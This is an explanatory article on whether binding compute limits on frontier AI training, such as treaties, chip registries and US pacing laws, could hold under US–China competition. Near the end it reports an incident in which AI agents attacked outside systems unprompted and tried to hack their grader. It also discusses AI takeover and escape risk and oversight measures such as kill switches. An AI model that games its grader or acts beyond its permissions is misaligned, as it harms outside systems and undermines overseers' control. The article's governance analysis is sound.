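# Binding limits on frontier AI training: could compute controls hold under competition?

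## Why compute is the proposed lever, and what a lasting limit would need

Binding limits on frontier AI training are laws or treaties, backed by penalties, that would restrict how much computing power a developer may use to build the most capable AI models. Supporters focus on computing power because every such model needs an enormous amount of it, and it comes from heavy, expensive machines that an inspector can find and count. Critics argue that a company or country that accepts a limit when its rivals do not may lose money, markets or military advantage. The case for limits therefore depends largely on whether they could hold under competition, above all between the United States and China.

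### From chips to a frontier model

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers step by step until the model does well at some task. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Frontier training is meant to produce a model at least as capable as any that exists.

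People in the field call computing power, and the chips that supply it, "compute". They measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and the size of a run is the total of all the operations in it. By the figures of Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. (FLOP/s, a unit that looks much the same, measures how fast a machine works.)

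An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or nearly 10²⁰ a day. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. At full speed, that cluster would need about two months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The data centre powers the chips and connects them so they work as one machine, and a training run occupies that machine for a block of time.

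Chips used to train AI models can later run finished models for customers, which is called inference. Amazon's cloud business has estimated that inference makes up 90% of its workload. A data center full of AI chips is therefore not, by itself, evidence of frontier training.

### Why regulators looked to compute

Building an AI model takes compute, data, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns) and skilled people. The standard argument for regulating compute rather than the rest comes from Sastry and colleagues, 19 researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They credit a 2018 study by T. Hwang as among the first to highlight the role of compute, but they drew up the list of four properties that later proposals rely on.

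Compute is the proposed lever partly because outsiders can detect it. A large AI cluster contains tens of thousands of chips, uses as much power as tens of thousands of American homes, and sits in a building that can cover several football fields. Owners can also withhold compute, because two developers cannot use the same chip at the same moment and whoever holds it can unplug it. Data and algorithms are harder to withhold, since anyone who has downloaded a paper can easily copy it. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Compute is also countable, so an inspector who knows how many chips a cluster has, and how fast they are, can work out the largest training run it could finish in a given time.

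Finally, the supply chain for AI chips is concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. Belfield compared this with nuclear technology, where each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three.

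These properties have weaknesses, most of which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. A builder could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Satellite images show a building but not the computation inside it, and training spread over many sites would be harder to detect. Countability is probably the strongest of the four properties, but it applies most easily to hardware, and enforcing a rule about training requires knowing how the hardware was used.

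Compute also appeals to regulators because developers know roughly how many FLOP a training run will take before it starts, whereas they often learn what the model can do only afterwards. Belfield gives this as the reason governments adopted compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a legal duty applies. By 2024, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP had emerged as a standard. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends thresholds as the best available tool for picking out potentially risky models and triggering further scrutiny, but treats them as insufficient on their own. That case does not automatically extend to using a threshold as a ceiling, because a ceiling has to hold dangerous capability down, while a trigger for scrutiny need only be a rough proxy for danger.

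### Where the word "containment" comes from

Many people in this debate call the wider aim containment. The term comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and now chief executive of Microsoft AI, who made it the theme of his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. In *FROM THE PAGE*, an extract from the book, Suleyman (2025) defines it as "the overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies".

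In 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan argued in *Foreign Affairs* for "containing" the Soviet Union, and the idea shaped US policy for the rest of the Cold War. Suleyman (2024), in *Containment for AI*, calls for an effort as broad as Kennan's but rejects the geopolitical meaning, because he wants a balance of power between people and their tools. His reading of history offers little encouragement to supporters of a limit. Europe had around 1,000 printing presses fifty years after Gutenberg, and Suleyman regards even nuclear weapons as a "very partial and uneasy exception" to the rule that technologies spread. His example of success, in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), was the aircraft, which strict licensing has made very safe.

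The two meanings of containment lead to different policies. A country can contain a rival without the rival's consent, for instance by refusing to sell it chips, but containing a technology that both countries are building takes some cooperation between them. NonZero Newsletter drew that conclusion from the Kennan parallel, arguing that AI calls for a change in foreign policy as large as Kennan's, but toward engagement with China. The technological sense is the relevant one for a training limit, and it means keeping AI's development and spread within limits that a society can enforce.

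### Three kinds of mandate

The mildest kind of mandate lets developers train above a threshold if they meet conditions such as notifying the government, passing safety tests or obtaining a licence. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report runs above 10²⁶ operations. Belfield outlines how a reporting requirement like this could develop into pre-approval, which regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

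A cap or halt goes further and forbids training above the threshold. Many drafts combine a cap with licensing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight proposals for international agreements, lists four that specify thresholds. All four prohibit training above a certain level, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and three also require a licence or monitoring above a lower level.

A speed limit lets capabilities grow, but more slowly. Sastry and colleagues describe two versions. With a quota, regulators restrict how many AI chips manufacturers may produce each year. With a "compute reserve", governments buy most or all of the leading chips at market price and release them in stages. If a six-monthly review found that AI was moving too fast, for example, the reserve might fill half of each order and hold back the rest. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers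 a cap that rises each time a condition in the agreement is met.

Finke points out that even a cap below the amount of compute in common use would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. In practice, a fixed cap on compute would therefore slow the growth of capability rather than halt it, and nobody can say in advance by how much.

Speed limits can also be based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits of this kind in November 2026. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but warned that the measure leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judged that such a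 limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

### Voluntary, binding, unilateral, mutual

Pachocki's limits would be voluntary, since each company would adopt them for itself and could drop them without legal penalty. A binding mandate would remove that choice. Whether or not a limit is binding, it is mutual rather than unilateral only if it also covers the main rivals. A US statute that capped every American developer would be binding, and it would be mutual between OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would still be unilateral in the competition with China.

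The race problem arises because a developer loses most by holding back alone. Suppose that two developers both believe a slower pace would be safer. If only one slows down, it loses customers and investors (or, if it is a state, military position), and the other builds the dangerous model anyway. Each has a reason to keep going whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies described their situation this way in a letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, on the "intense competitive pressure" facing companies and countries. Sastry and colleagues observe that regulation covering every actor would be one way out, but doubt that it is feasible across rival geopolitical blocs.

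### Seven conditions for a limit that lasts

Seven things would have to be true for a compulsory limit to hold under this pressure. They matter more for some mandates than for others. A duty to run safety tests burdens a compliant developer far less than a halt does, so rivals gain less by cheating, and the duty can hold even if these conditions are met less fully.

1. Limiting compute limits dangerous capability. Belfield says openly that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or if distributed training advanced. Recent evidence is awkward here. In December 2026, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that had pushed the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum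 post, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply noted that the strongest Claude models may well have used more. Even so, a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, where two of the drafts put it, would not have touched any model below 10²⁶. Some drafters respond by restricting research as well as compute, an approach that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines.

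2. Others see cheating before it pays. What counts is how verification compares with breakout time, the time a cheat needs to gain a decisive advantage. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. Inspectors who needed a year to notice a new site would be too late, while inspectors who needed a few weeks might not be.

3. One agreement binds the main rivals together. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If American developers alone stopped for longer than that, and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the lead would change hands. (They might not keep it up, if part of their progress comes from following the leader.)

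4. Each rival prefers mutual restraint to racing. The usual account of the race problem takes this for granted. But a government that expects to win, or that thinks the danger exaggerated, faces no dilemma at all. Finke attributes states' acceptance of intrusive nuclear inspections to a strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. He assumes that governments negotiating over AI would feel similarly, partly because leading figures in American and Chinese AI have signed a statement comparing the risks. That is some evidence about the experts and much weaker evidence about the governments.

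5. Penalties are credible and fast. Against a company, a government can refuse access to advanced chips, as Belfield suggests. Against a great power the options are thinner. Finke mentions sanctions and referral to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. He also mentions proposals under which signatories would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could shut it down. Without such keys, he expects reputation to be the main reason to comply. Speed matters as much as severity, because the time to detect a violation plus the time to respond has to be shorter than breakout time.

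6. Outsiders and secret projects cannot catch up in time. A cap gives every country outside the agreement a fixed target. Finke imagines a non-signatory that was far behind, acquires enough chips to train at the limit and starts building. He recommends that signatories be able to withdraw at four months' notice, so that they could stay ahead of it. The danger also grows with time. Sastry and colleagues expect the cost of any given capability to keep falling, until hardware too ordinary to regulate can do what only a frontier cluster could do before.

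7. Domestic support lasts, and the limit has an exit rule. A chip quota could cut chipmakers' profits and, Sastry and colleagues warn, provoke persistent opposition from powerful firms. The public has money at stake too: Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%. An exit rule tells all these people what would end the restriction, but it is hard to write. If the limit simply expires on a known date, developers can spend the last months preparing to surge past it. If it ends when experts agree that AI is safe, governments may not accept the experts' verdict. Finke looked at nuclear, biological and environmental treaties and found none that specified criteria for ending the whole agreement. His recommendation is a fixed period, with a new organisation at the start of it to work out when development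 could safely go on, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

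## The draft agreements and laws: what each would forbid and who would enforce it

Researchers and the head of one AI company have proposed treaties and laws that would set a binding limit. The proposals differ most over China. Two would include it from the start, while the others would have the United States go first, alone or with its allies.

### A treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. It has fifteen articles, written for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the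 agreement sets low limits on training. Any unauthorised training above those limits would count as an attempt to build artificial superintelligence.

The central clause bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. This limit is a hundredth of the usual reporting threshold of 10²⁶, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show inspectors its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate clause bans post-training (further training of a finished model) above 10²³ FLOP, including for every model that existed before the treaty. Companies could keep running those older models for customers. A technical body could allow larger runs for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

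Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered, monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms can make up for having fewer chips. The restrictions would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of faster AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Each country would set its own penalties for researchers who broke these restrictions, and American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work in the restricted fields.

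### What sixteen chips can do

The limits on training make sense only alongside the limit on unregistered hardware. A training run might achieve 40% of an H100's peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen H100s would perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations would take about 18 days, and a run of 10²⁴ would take about five years. Larger clusters would take much less time.

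| Limit in the treaty | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 20,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (permission needed) | 18 days | 7 hours | 21 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | 6 months | 3 days | 3.5 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (training ban) | 5 years | 29 days | 35 hours |

Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100 chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. They assume that the chips run at 50% of their peak speed and use FP8, an 8-bit number format in which an H100 works about twice as fast as it does in 16-bit formats.

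On either set of assumptions, someone with an unregistered cluster could not practically reach the threshold for the training ban. They could easily exceed the 10²² limit, so small developers' compliance with the duty to ask permission depends largely on their honesty. The post-training ban looks weaker than the training ban, because the owner of sixteen H100s could exceed its limit in between two and a half and six months by starting from a capable older model that anyone can download.

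Larger hidden clusters are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. A thousand hidden H100s would reach the banned level in about a month. A registered data centre with 20,000 H100s could reach it in a day and a half, between occasional visits, so the treaty requires continuous monitoring there.

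All these times assume that a FLOP yields the same capability every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, the hundredfold gap between 10²² and 10²⁴ would close in a little over four years, and sixteen chips could then train, in under three weeks, a model as capable as one the treaty bans today. The research ban is meant to prevent this, and it is probably the hardest part of the treaty to check. Roughly 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, few enough for governments to track. But Scher and colleagues concede that developing a different kind of AI might take only a few people and ordinary hardware.

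### Who would police the treaty

An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty. Under the council, the technical body would keep the chip register and could change the thresholds at once in an emergency, though the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection. If the council agreed, the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

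But the council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each block an inspection on their own territory, or a formal finding that they had broken the treaty. Each might still learn of the other's cheating through its own intelligence efforts. It could then use the "Protective Actions" clause, which lets any member act on credible evidence against another member or an outsider without the council's prior approval. Sanctions and appeals to the UN Security Council should come first unless time is short. After that, the permitted actions range from cyberattacks on data centres to military strikes, and members agree in advance not to retaliate. The threat of such attacks may well deter a small country, but it is much harder to believe between two nuclear powers, which leaves sanctions as the main penalty there.

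Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist and that the United States would be giving up its lead. They sketch stages that could build toward the treaty, beginning with joint declarations and shared information.

### Plan A: slowing down together

The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, wants to slow AI development rather than halt it. Its 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the deal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

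Plan A would prohibit rapid leaps in capability driven by AI systems doing AI research, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. Data centres used for frontier training would publish their methods, while those serving customers would stay private. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, each country would first declare its compute, and the whole world would then pause new training runs. After long negotiations, training would resume under the new rules on openness.

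Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes checks that would begin with the chips. The United States and China would move nearly all their AI chips into licensed data centres, and each could send auditors to inspect the other's centres. Auditors would also work in the chip factories. In the interview's summary, each country regulates its own companies while everyone else verifies the results. Plan A has no counterpart to the treaty's two-member council. The deal would start with these two countries and eventually include every country that has a major AI programme or controls part of the chip supply chain.

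The most original part of Plan A is its penalty for breaking the deal. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power the other had built since signing. The two sides could hold kill switches for each other's data centres, or each could build in a third country (American data centres in Mongolia, Chinese ones in Canada), where an attack would be less likely to start a war. Scher and colleagues also considered kill switches but left them out of their draft. Plan A's penalty is more credible than air strikes on a nuclear power, provided both governments would agree to it beforehand.

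Critics doubt the politics more than the engineering. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Taiwan, the Netherlands and other suppliers have their own interests and leverage and would bargain hard. He makes the same complaint about Canada and Mongolia, which Plan A treats as convenient locations. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A has a lot of detail on making compute visible but no procedures for making decisions. The treaty does have a council, though its members can deadlock it.

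The plan's supporters also seem to regard politics as a greater danger than covert projects. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* puts the chance that a covert project would build AI better than the top human experts before 2040 at around 10%, and the chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade by then at "more like 50%".

### Four options for the United States alone

In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four options the US government could pursue without China, ordered from easiest to hardest to carry out.

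The simplest proposal is a temporary pause. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. Companies might still stockpile training data for later, and the pause is meant as a stopgap.

A looser rule would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. They would have to publish the code and results of the safety work, with limited exceptions. Auditors then wouldn't need to judge what counts as safety, because a company that counted other research toward the 25% would be paying for results its competitors could use. Companies would also have to stop training on customers' data or buying AI-generated data, since an outside "customer" could otherwise do some of the research for them.

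Instead of dividing compute, the government could limit which models companies use for AI research, for instance to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would constrain companies most if AI began to improve itself quickly. People who doubt that this will happen should therefore expect the rule to have little effect, which may make it easier to pass.

The fourth option is a ceiling on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that each company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum for each company, perhaps 1% a month. That figure comes from an illustration with three companies, in which a full-speed race lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk, while a regulated one carries about 40%. Three companies each at 1% a month for 18 months would run a combined risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. But a slowdown takes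 longer than a race, and over 30 months the same ceiling would permit a combined risk of about 60%. To limit the total risk, the monthly ceiling therefore has to fall as the slowdown lengthens.

Under all four options, auditors with employee-level access could do most of the checking. The authors do not specify the penalties. They agree that strict limits should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, but disagree about whether to begin now. Their median forecasts for that level of automation fall between 2027 and 2030.

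The obvious objection to the domestic options is that China could catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. If China came close, the United States could speed up again. The domestic options are therefore easy to start but short-lived, and the AI Futures Project estimates that they might gain about a year.

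### Speed limits in American law

Two of the four options have reached a state legislature. SB 27, a California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, would cap the share of compute that the largest developers may spend on frontier research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. It would bind developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Lifland, Halstead and Stein-Perlman, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). The compute threshold only helps determine which developers are covered. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

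In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists five principles for the federal law he wants: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a company), speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. His speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, at most a third of the nine months that the AI Futures Project suggests. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already applies a 14-day waiting period to itself.

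Amodei's law would bind frontier companies in the United States, and evaluators inside the companies would check whether they complied. None of the five principles sets a penalty or an exit rule. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He combines pacing with export controls and talks with China. A short wait fits this position because it would use up only part of the American lead. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

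### Withholding chips

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that failed to meet the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. Those safeguards would build on domestic rules that apply extra scrutiny to training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that would rise over time. Countries that complied would have access to the chips and could keep building larger models.

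The agency would monitor compliance, and a registry would track each chip from factory to data centre. Belfield thinks reports from as few as six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start the registry. A country that lost access could regain it by complying again.

The penalty works because AI chips go out of date within a few years, which makes them hard to stockpile. But it works slowly, so a country that already had a frontier cluster could finish a dangerous training run before the shortage affected it. The scheme would also put little pressure on China, which Belfield expects to stay outside the agency. When he wrote, US export controls already denied China the best chips, so it had little left to lose, although the prospect of regaining access might tempt it to join.

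### How a limit would end

The treaty's ban has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, including years of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and a global AI project under international monitoring. Permanently raising the thresholds would require the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the ban in force indefinitely. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even then, other members could use force against it if it began work on superintelligence.

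Finke recommends that a similar cap last for a fixed period of five years. If the parties could not agree by then on conditions for relaxing the cap, they could extend it by two years or end it. Deadlock would therefore preserve the ban under the treaty, but under Finke's plan a government that wanted to race could refuse an extension and wait for the cap to expire. Finke accepts that risk because he thinks countries with no plausible way out are more likely to cheat. A country that withdrew could also keep its chips.

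Finke graded seven approaches to relaxing a limit by how accurately each tracks the danger and how easily everyone could verify it, and none scored high on both. A fixed date is easy to verify but has no connection to whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research tracks the danger best, but governments could argue about it for years. Finke describes one safety test in which paid attackers spent 3,000 hours on a system and none broke it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people broke it on all ten within five days. A treaty that had treated the first result as proof of safety would have lifted the limit too early.

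Ending a long limit is also risky, because chips would accumulate during it. The AI Futures Project warns that developers could use them for a very fast surge once the deal dissolved. Plan A's kill switches are meant partly to address this risk. A domestic limit that lasted only a year would allow fewer chips to accumulate.

### Which conditions the drafts meet

None of the drafts does much to make the United States and China prefer restraint to racing. The two that include China assume that both countries already do, and the American proposals are meant to work without that preference while the United States leads.

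| Condition | Draft treaty | Plan A | Four domestic options | Amodei's law | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limiting compute limits capability | Provides: research bans, adjustable thresholds | Provides: slows AI-driven research as well | Provides: limits research compute, models or risk | Provides in part: slows self-improvement directly | Assumes |
| 2. Others see cheating in time | Provides, but either power can block challenge inspections | Provides: mutual auditors | Provides: auditors inside companies | Provides: embedded evaluators | Provides: chip registry and audits |
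| 3. One agreement binds the main rivals | Provides | Provides | Does not provide | Does not provide; adds talks with China | Does not provide; China probably outside |
| 4. Rivals prefer restraint | Assumes | Assumes | Relies on the American lead | Relies on the American lead | Provides for chip importers only |
| 5. Penalties are credible and fast | Provides, up to military force; doubtful between great powers | Provides: destruction of compute | Assumes | Assumes | Provides, but slowly |
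| 6. Outsiders cannot catch up | Provides: chip embargo, force | Provides in part: near-complete chip tracking | Assumes a lead of about a year | Relies on export controls | Assumes no rival chip supply |
| 7. Support lasts and an exit exists | Suggests exit conditions; assumes support | Aims for about 2040; assumes support | Can end if China closes in; companies keep most revenue | Assumes | Restores access on compliance; assumes support |

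## The arguments for and against compulsion

The drafts are all based on the premise that governments should force AI developers to hold back. Some critics reject any such limit, however many countries adopt it. Others would accept a limit that covered China but oppose one that bound American companies alone.

### The case for a legal limit

The central argument for a limit is that safety work takes time. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, makes this argument most fully in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Developers have to learn how to make each new generation of AI safe before they build it. If they race ahead before finishing that work, the next generation could kill or disempower everyone, so somebody must be able to hold development back until the safety work catches up. In his view, anyone who finds such scenarios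 realistic and still opposes restraint is in effect planning to die in them. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will do much of the safety work, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but even AI systems would need some time.

Some people building the models share the worry. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

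Someone could accept all this and still think it is too early to slow down. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to go fastest once a fully capable system exists and researchers can test it directly, so a few months of delay at that point might achieve more than a year of delay would now. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, agrees that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, and compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks today's models are capable enough that researchers can learn a great deal from them about what goes wrong.

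Supporters also argue from consent, because a company that builds dangerous AI puts everyone at risk, including people who never agreed to it. Governments already make airlines and nuclear power stations prove they are safe before operating. Carlsmith concludes that a company whose mistakes could kill every living person should meet at least the same standard, and that the law should stop it from proceeding until a neutral third party has certified its work. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give the decision to a citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments.

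But delay also harms people who never agreed to it, such as a patient who dies waiting for a cure that faster progress would have found. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have more reason than the young and healthy to want advanced AI soon. The appeal to consent is therefore a good argument for public control over the pace of AI, but it does not establish that the pace should be slow, since a citizens' assembly could vote to speed up.

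A third argument for compulsion is that promises are not enough, because only a rule covering all competitors removes the disadvantage of holding back alone. Carlsmith notes that a leading company can use its lead to do safety work, but only until its rivals catch up. A company that drops out altogether leaves the others taking the same risks. Scientific American reported a similar view from Anthropic, that a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part.

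Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry cannot restrain itself at all. He observes that Amodei is very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei often compares evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties.

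Amodei responds that restraint can sometimes benefit a company. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This probably works for practices that place little burden on a company, but it is less likely to work for a long delay. Amodei himself wants the law to impose a longer waiting period than the one Anthropic has adopted on its own.

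The last argument is that losing control of an AI system could be irreversible, because a system that had escaped could resist any attempt to restrict it. Nobody knows when that might become possible, and laws and inspectorates take years to build, so they have to exist beforehand. Amodei bases his case for urgency on a recent incident. In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

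Bostrom warns, however, that if a pause comes too soon, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. This is a reason to prepare a limit now and apply it when the evidence justifies it, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". Most of the preparation (tracking chips, training inspectors, passing a law that defines when the limit takes effect) would be useful even if the government never applied the limit.

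### Objections to any limit

**Delay costs lives.** About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that safe superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. He supposes that it would lower everyone's annual risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise the average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching then increases life expectancy if

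(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is usually less than ten years, and often only months in the versions where research speeds up once the system exists. The delay is short if safety research goes very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and also if it goes very slowly, because waiting achieves little.

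Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, and he says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. Carlsmith calls leaving out future generations "a morally glaring omission". He also disputes Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, or one person in 40, which Bostrom chose to match 40 years of remaining life. Carlsmith uses 0.75%, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year.

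The choice of death rate changes how much a delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile. Suppose launching today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and all we care about is each person's chance of surviving to enjoy a safe launch. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 2 percentage points at Bostrom's death rate, or 0.6 points at Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's rate seems better for short delays, since most people alive today are unlikely to die in the next few years. Bostrom's argument is therefore much stronger against a ban lasting decades than against a delay of two or three years. His preferred plan, to develop quickly and then pause briefly before deployment, may also need to be required by law, because a company with close rivals could lose too much by pausing even briefly.

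Delay also reduces economic growth. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote in August 2026 that slowing AI would be "a drastic step", given what AI could do for medicine and robotics. But a limit on training leaves today's models in use. They think a well-designed limit could even spread the benefits faster, if companies moved staff and chips from building the next model to applying current ones.

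**The enforcer could become oppressive.** As algorithms improve, cheating takes less compute, so an enforcer trying to catch every cheat would eventually have to watch researchers and fairly ordinary computers as well as large data centres. It could easily abuse that much power. Bostrom lists a shift toward totalitarianism among the ways a pause could go wrong. Carlsmith, who supports restraint, agrees that the surveillance needed to rule out secret research on algorithms would be "extremely scary", and much more so than inspecting data centres.

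He worries less about regulation inside one country. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise approve models without controlling them. This is harder between rival countries. An international body would have to see how a new American model works before approving it, and the United States would assume that China's representatives were passing the secrets home. The obvious ways around this are to merge everyone's AI projects into one or to let a single country enforce the rules on the rest, but either would concentrate power.

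In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz concedes that keeping control of very fast AI progress means letting some group of people steer it, and he takes that as a reason to design the group's powers carefully. Leaving AI companies alone has a similar risk. Fist and Khan point out that these companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If progress sped up, one company could gain a large private advantage in hacking or persuasion.

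The strength of this objection depends on what the enforcer has to police. It is a serious problem for the draft treaty, which restricts research as well as compute, and a smaller one for a rule about how a few American companies divide up their chips. Carlsmith suggests spreading authority across several bodies and making their powers expire, though a government that wants to race could wait for the expiry date.

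**Rules protect the companies that helped write them.** The leading AI companies have the most influence over any limit and can best afford to comply with it, while the limit may shut out newcomers. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the companies' calls for a slowdown may be sincere but says extra time would also help them strategically. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a costly race to build the biggest model may no longer be a good sales pitch.

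O'Callahan (2026), who signed the July letter from AI company employees, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he believes everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He suspects that some critics look for hidden motives because the alternative, that the danger is real, is disturbing. He may well be right about the signatories, but a sincere person can still support a rule that shuts out competitors.

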